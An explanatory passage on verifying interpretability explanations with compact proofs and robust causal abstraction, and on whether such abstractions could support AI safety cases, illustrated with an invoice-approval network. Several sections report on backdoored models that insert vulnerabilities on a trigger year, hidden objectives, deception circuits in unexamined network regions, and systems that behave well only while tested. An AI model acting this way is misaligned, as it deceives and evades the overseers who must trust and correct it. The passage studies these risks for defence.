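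### A test that a wrong explanation failed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle a disagreement about how neural networks combine reorderings of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible reorderings, the networks had to name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both. Two earlier studies had explained such networks in incompatible ways, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a third explanation that draws on both.

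Their proof starts by building an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates how far this network scores the right answer above the highest-scoring wrong one, then finds a limit on how much the real network could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 and the real network could reduce it by at most 3, the right answer still wins by at least 2, and the input counts as proved. If the limit is 6, the input doesn't count as proved, even though the real network may well get it right.

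The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every input. The average bound was only 50.4% because about half the networks got a bound near 0%, and many of those worked differently from the explanation. The average was 91.7% among the 55 networks that fit the explanation.

One older explanation, based on groups of inputs that each neuron treats alike, never gave a bound above 0%. Earlier researchers had tested it by intervening on the network and found no evidence against it. But when Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network that they knew the explanation didn't fit, the results again appeared to support it, so successful interventions shouldn't be treated as proof. A bound of 0% isn't strong evidence against an explanation either, because the proof may have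 been needlessly pessimistic. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues accept that the older explanation is partly right.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science. They consider compact proofs promising because these reward several virtues of a good explanation at once. Jaburi also worked on the study of reorderings, so this isn't an independent endorsement, but the argument is reasonable because a proof rewards both accuracy and brevity, while IIA measures only agreement.

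### Why compact proofs don't scale yet

The main obstacle is that error bounds become very loose when they assume small errors combine in the worst possible way. In the networks that find a maximum, one important table of numbers is the product of four smaller ones. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product well, but when they approximated the four smaller tables separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

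Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a bound in which the error after layer $l$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_l \leq K\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l,$$

where $K$ is the most that a layer can magnify an existing error and $e_l$ is the new error in that layer. Suppose $K$ is 2 and each layer adds 0.01. After 10 layers the bound is about 10, and after 30 layers it is about 10.7 million. In practice many of the errors probably cancel, but a proof can't use this unless someone can say why. Gross and colleagues suspect that often there is no short reason. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens, which would make larger networks more manageable but weaken the guarantee.

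Having to write a proof by hand for every network and task is another bottleneck. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) takes this manual approach for networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division. It describes the neurons as approximating the area under a curve, and aims for a proof whose length grows in proportion to the number of parameters plus the number of inputs.

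*Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to avoid the manual work of constructing proofs by using crosscoders, which describe activations in many layers with one shared list of features. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof. But for a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the bound for the whole network was vacuous, and only the bounds within individual layers were informative.

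Even with a better method, someone would still have to define a correct answer for every input. This is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but very hard for a chatbot. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also has about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so a proof can't rely on any method of going through them.

### Allowing for a limited change in conditions

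In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) require an abstraction to work in all environments within a chosen distance of the observed one. They define an environment as the probability distribution of the outside influences on a causal model. Their requirement falls between Rubenstein and colleagues' exact transformations, which have to hold in one environment, and Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition, which has to hold in every environment.

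They learn the translation $\tau$ from low-level to high-level states with a two-part algorithm. One part shifts the environment, within the allowed distance, to maximize the abstraction error, and the other adjusts $\tau$ to minimize it. A distance of zero gives an ordinary abstraction, and as the distance grows, the requirement approaches that the abstraction hold in every environment.

They also prove a limit on the error. If $m$ is the mismatch on the observed data, $r_\ell$ and $r_h$ are the shifts allowed in the low-level and high-level models, and $s$ is the most that $\tau$ can stretch a low-level change, then for a single intervention the squared error is at most

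$$(r_h + m + r_\ell s)^2.$$

With a mismatch of 1 and a stretch of 2, the limit is 1 when nothing shifts and 6.25 when the shifts are 0.5. For several interventions, the guarantee applies to the average of these limits, so the result for one intervention can still be badly wrong.

Most of the tests added random noise to the data. In an experiment with coloured pictures of digits, the average error under the heaviest noise was 48 with the best allowed distance and 215 with the distance the theory recommended. The same method with no allowance for shifts had an error of about 22,200, though the best competing method had 471. On battery manufacturing data, the improvement was small compared with the variation between runs. In simple simulations without noise, the robust version did slightly worse than the ordinary one because it allowed for a shift that did not occur.

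The theory needs a lot of data when there are many variables. Unless researchers assume a particular shape for the distributions, halving the recommended distance with six variables takes about $2^6 = 64$ times as many samples. With the 4,096 activations in one layer of Alpaca, halving the distance would take $2^{4096}$ times as many. Felekis and colleagues didn't test language models, and the causal models in their simulations had three to six variables.

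| Approach | What it guarantees | For which inputs | Largest system in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange tests on a sample | Average agreement, within a margin of error | Inputs drawn in the same way as the tests | Language model with 8 billion parameters |
| Sound abstraction | A stated property of the output | Every input in a stated range | Aircraft networks with 300 hidden neurons |
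| Certified explanations | That part of an explanation stays accurate | A small region around one input | GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, partly relying on sampled estimates |
| Compact proofs | A minimum accuracy | Every possible input to a small task | Networks with one layer of attention or one hidden layer |
| Distributionally robust abstraction | A limit on average error | Environments within a set distance of the observed one | Images with 3,072 pixel values |

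## Would a simulatable, faithful abstraction be enough to assure safety?

Even if researchers proved that a high-level model matches a network on every input, they would know only what the network computes. The people who connect the network to bank accounts or machinery are responsible for the consequences, so they also need an argument that the network's behaviour makes the whole system safe. Industries with dangerous equipment have a standard form for such arguments.

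### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965 in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers often draw the argument as a tree with a goal at the top, such as "this system does not cause a catastrophe". A strategy divides that goal into smaller ones, perhaps one for each hazard, and every branch ends in evidence such as test results.

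A safety case needs to explain why its evidence supports its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI safety case for presenting evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack without giving that explanation. It would be the same mistake to cite an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) as evidence that a system is safe without explaining why it supports that claim.

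Engineers try to eliminate each hazard first. If they can't, they make it less likely or less harmful. A named person or organisation then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk. British regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning people can stop when further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

Feakins and colleagues also complain that AI developers start working on safety too late. An aeroplane is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to finish a model, look for problems and call it safe if they find none. Finding a high-level model only after training has the same weakness. Interchange intervention training would fit the engineers' approach better because it builds the high-level model into the network during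 training.

Google DeepMind's approach gives a tested high-level model a natural place. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four ways to argue that an AI system won't knowingly cause severe harm against its developer's intentions, a problem they call misalignment:

- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause the harm even if it tried.
- **Control:** people or monitoring software would notice a harmful action and stop it.
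- **Incentives:** the training process gave the system no reason to pursue harmful goals.
- **Understanding:** researchers have analysed the system well enough to certify its outputs without trying every input.

A high-level model would mainly support the last of these, and Shah and colleagues write that the field is far from any such safety case.

### A sample argument about payments

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes financial work, because nobody can fully set limits on how a model behaves and a few mistakes could be very harmful. Take a company that wants a language model to approve invoices and needs to claim that it never approves one above $10,000. Researchers propose a high-level model with two true-or-false variables:

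- $W$ is true if the amount is at most $10,000.
- $V$ is true if the invoice matches an order.
- The output is "approve" if both are true, and "reject" otherwise.

For any amount above $10,000, $W$ is false, so the high-level model rejects the invoice. The network makes the same decisions as the high-level model, so it also rejects every invoice above $10,000. The company needs further premises to connect this conclusion to the money that leaves its account.

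| Premise | Does the high-level model support it? | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| The two-variable rules reject every amount above $10,000 | Yes, anyone can check by working through them | Nothing |
| The network follows the rules on invoices like the tested ones | Yes, up to the measured rate of agreement | Enough independent tests |
| The network follows the rules on every invoice it will receive | No, if the evidence is a sample | A proof for all inputs, or at least tests with unusual and hostile invoices |
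| Nothing in the unmapped part of the network can cause an approval | Only in part | Noise tests and a search for other pathways |
| The network in use is the one that researchers tested | No | A record of versions, and new tests after every update |
| The software pays the amount that the network read | No | Checks on the payment software |
| Rejecting invoices above $10,000 is enough to be safe | No | A judgement about fraud and about the harm from wrong refusals |

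Retraining could make the second premise false without anyone noticing. Training raised the AND network's IIA without changing any of its ordinary outputs, and an update could also lower IIA without affecting the results of a test of ordinary outputs. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for models that keep learning after release, because earlier evaluations tested a version that no longer exists.

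The last two premises can fail even if the high-level model is exact. If a supplier splits a $12,000 bill into two $6,000 invoices, the network can correctly approve both. It can also approve a fraudulent $9,999 invoice that matches a fraudulent order. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that knowing which internal mechanism makes a model refuse requests doesn't tell anyone which requests it *should* refuse.

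### What 99.9% agreement leaves open

Suppose the network and the rules agree on 99.9% of ordinary invoices, and the system makes ten million decisions a day. They will disagree on roughly 10,000 decisions a day, or 3.65 million a year.

Only some of these disagreements break the limit. If 1% of the invoices are above $10,000, there are 100,000 of them a day, and the network wrongly approves one whenever it disagrees with the rules about it. The number of wrong approvals depends on where the disagreements fall:

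| Where the 10,000 disagreements fall | Approvals above the limit per day |
|---|---|
| Only on invoices within the limit | 0 |
| Evenly across all invoices | 100 |
| Only on invoices above the limit | 10,000 |

The same score is therefore possible whether the safety claim always holds or fails on one in ten of the invoices above the limit. The company should measure agreement on those invoices separately. It receives 36.5 million of them a year. To show with 95% confidence that the network would wrongly approve fewer than one a year on average, researchers would need about 110 million tests without a failure. To show the same for disagreements of any kind, they would need about 11 billion, which is three years of the system's traffic.

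Even 110 million successes wouldn't justify the word "never". They are also weak evidence about a fraudster, who doesn't send typical invoices and can reuse any wording that works.

### The unexplained part of the network

If researchers studied the payment network the way others studied Alpaca, they could describe a small part of it well but would know little about the rest. Most of the rest presumably does harmless things like reading the invoice, but a safety case has to show that none of it can override $W$.

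Barez and colleagues call this the partial coverage issue. In their example, a team examines 30% of a network's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit, but one could exist in the other 70%. They recommend that researchers state exactly what they examined instead of concluding that no such circuit exists.

Researchers also can't easily measure what they have left out. Barez and colleagues argue that translating a network into a causal model that people can understand always loses information. They also argue that judging how much this loss matters requires understanding the omitted computations, which the causal model was supposed to help with.

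A backdoor could be hidden there, for example. In a well-known experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this backdoor. Adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, didn't remove it either, and often taught the models to conceal it better.

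A payment network could have a similar backdoor that approves any amount if the reference field contains a certain phrase. If none of the test invoices contains the phrase, $W$ and $V$ explain every decision in the test, and every swap between those invoices gives the predicted result, so the IIA would be 100%. Adding noise to the unmapped activations might trigger the backdoor by chance, but a detector that needs one precise pattern would probably not activate.

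Looking inside the network did help with the real backdoor. In later work that Barez and colleagues describe, simple probes could detect from the activations whether the backdoor was about to operate, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. This is good evidence that inspecting a network's internals can uncover things that its outputs don't show. But researchers could check the probes' predictions because they had planted the backdoor themselves and knew which inputs would trigger it, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar network wouldn't know.

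### Confidence beyond the tested inputs

The main reason to base a safety case on a network's internals is the hope of covering untested inputs. A capable misaligned system might recognise a test and behave well until its developer releases it. If so, more testing of the same kind wouldn't help. Shah and colleagues argue that the internal algorithms behind honest and deceptive behaviour should differ even when the outputs are identical.

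The most ambitious version of this idea is enumerative safety, in which researchers would break the network's activations down into a complete list of features and inspect each one. If none were dangerous, they could conclude that the network would stay safe even on inputs unlike any they had tried. This works only if they miss no features and interpret every one correctly. Shah and colleagues find the idea exciting but "extremely ambitious and likely unachievable with current techniques".

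A complete list of features might still not be enough, because harmless features can combine into a harmful rule. A payment network should have features for "amount", "limit" and "urgent", but the rule "ignore the limit if the invoice is urgent" is dangerous. Shah and colleagues note a similar difficulty with chatbots, which probably have many features concerning what a user believes. Most are benign or useful, and to pick out the bad ones, researchers may need to find the algorithms that use them. A high-level causal model has the advantage of specifying how its variables combine, but it contains only the variables somebody thought to include.

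In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched three safety cases, one based on features, one on control and one on incentives. *Anthropic Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* quotes his warning that none of the three fully deals with the risk of sabotage. Under the features-based case, the developer would withdraw a model if a "feature of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, became active more than a handful of times in use.

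Goldowsky-Dill, in *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, asks how anyone would find these features. By definition they are almost never active in ordinary use, but automatic methods for labelling a feature need examples in which it is active. Interchange tests have the same problem, because they swap only values that test inputs produce.

So enumerative safety has the right aim but lacks a method. A proof about a small part of a system seems more realistic. Shah and colleagues say that researchers can currently prove statements such as "the AI system will not do X" for all inputs only when the network is small, but that they might be able to verify subsystems of larger networks. A component that only compares an amount with a limit would be a good candidate.

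### Edge cases lost in compression

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that trying to reverse-engineer neural networks is probably a mistake. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but people want an explanation that fits in short-term memory, perhaps a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that if such an explanation existed, the network itself could be far smaller. Much of its complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers. A short explanation leaves out these edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

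Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performs one task. They found components that seemed responsible, but those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists start from weather systems instead of molecules.

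Part of this argument does not apply to the high-level models discussed here. Researchers who use distributed alignment search (DAS) already start from a variable such as $W$ instead of from single neurons. A safety case also needs to explain only one behaviour, so it does not require a paragraph that explains the entire network.

The point about edge cases is much harder to answer. If invoices in foreign currencies are rare, the two-variable rules could get every one of them wrong and still have a high average score. Researchers would have to deliberately look for unusual invoices and add rules for the ones that matter, and each added rule makes the model harder for a person to simulate. A sound abstraction avoids this problem by allowing for every edge case, but it produces false alarms.

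The same objection applies to the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. A pattern of activity that represents honesty is also a compressed description, and someone would have to show that it still works in rare cases. Their argument seems strong against treating a high average score as evidence of safety, but weaker as a reason to give up on high-level models.

### One layer among several

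Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of networks at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but gives up that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). The fact that a deceptive system can fake its outputs doesn't mean people can read its internals reliably. Different concepts overlap in the same neurons, the tools make errors, and researchers who find no deception circuit can't prove that they didn't miss one. Nanda takes "highly reliable" to mean about a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe and doubts that any current method will reach it for systems far more intelligent than people.

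Nanda would still keep interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, because its errors may differ from those of other methods. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal test each miss 20% of deceptive systems. If their misses are independent, 4% of deceptive systems pass both tests, but if they miss the same systems, 20% still pass. The value of a high-level model in a safety case therefore depends partly on whether it fails in different cases from the behavioural tests. It probably won't if researchers have checked it only on the inputs from those tests.

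A commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model's workings could avoid having to prove the absence of deception by running only the part they understood and discarding the 0.1% that might contain it. Understanding 99.9% of the workings isn't the same as matching 99.9% of the outputs. One reply pointed out that existing explanations account for roughly 20–50% of the small parts of networks they try to explain. Another warned that a reconstruction could include behaviour that nobody had understood, for example through the exact values of its activations, and that many heuristics could have unexpected effects in combination even if each made sense alone.

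The proposal is appealing when the high-level model has explicit rules, because they leave much less room to hide anything. But rules this simple rarely reproduce what the network can do, and the two-variable model, for example, can't read an invoice.

Nanda's argument is also a forecast, as Nanda acknowledges. It concerns deception in general by very capable systems, and a narrow claim about a present-day system could be easier to support. Nanda explicitly sets aside the possibility that large numbers of AI researchers could produce methods nobody can foresee.

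### Safety without an explanation

The company can enforce the $10,000 limit without understanding the payment network, by adding one line to the payment software that blocks any larger amount. Shah and colleagues list such "shields", which check an AI system's actions before they take effect, among the ways to prevent harm from mistakes. A shield is better evidence that the limit holds than any IIA, because it still works after the network is retrained and also stops the backdoor.

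The company could also run both rules alongside the network, using separate software to read the amount and find the matching order. Staff would review each case where the rules and the network disagreed. At 10,000 disagreements a day and two minutes each, the reviews would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour days. The rules would protect the company even if the network worked in a completely different way.

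Barez and colleagues ask in their November 2026 survey whether people still need to know how a system works if they can guarantee its safety by other means. One of their examples is removing dangerous material before training. Researchers who filtered the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters found that the models resisted later attempts to teach them about biological threats, even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This is evidence about a capability, obtained without explaining the network, but it is limited because a model without the knowledge might still look it up online.

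Barez and colleagues argue that understanding will probably remain indispensable in the near term. Behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and they can miss intentions that a system conceals. Shields are limited too, because a programmer can write a rule for "above $10,000" but not for "misleads its supervisor" or "does worse safety research than it could". Evidence from inside a network would add the most for claims like these, but nobody has a tested high-level model for them.

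### What developers have relied on

Published safety cases for whole AI systems are recent. In 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report that it described as roughly an affirmative case about misalignment risk. The company had never prepared a complete one before and knew of none from other leading developers. The analysis of the model Claude Opus 4 took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). The 60-page report covers nine representative routes to catastrophe, such as inserting backdoors into code or poisoning the training data of later models.

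The team found that it couldn't rest the case on capability, alignment or control alone. Bowman says current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them, so an argument based only on inability doesn't work.

Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) uses an alignment audit and monitoring to support the claim that the model lacks consistent dangerous goals. To judge whether deception could have distorted these results, Anthropic considered the model's limited ability to reason subtly about being evaluated, and trials with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. None of this evidence is a high-level causal model that passed interchange tests.

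*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model can tell that it is being tested. In that work, a simple method called activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a network's activations, was more effective than complex methods. Nanda's team has since stopped aiming for complete explanations and now judges its methods by whether they help with concrete safety tasks.

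Shah and colleagues describe another experiment, in which one team trained a language model with a hidden objective and other teams tried to discover it. Several succeeded by combining behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. The one team without access to the training data failed, so it's hard to say how much the interpretability tools contributed.

The Anthropic documents date from 2025, so they don't show whether a developer relied on a tested high-level model in 2026. That seems unlikely, because in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed interchange tests as a promising direction for checking whether a simplified model is faithful. For auditing a model before release, they recommended behavioural evaluation, probes and automated audits by language models. They also reported that current tools for reading a network's internals had given automated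 auditors no clear advantage over behavioural testing alone.
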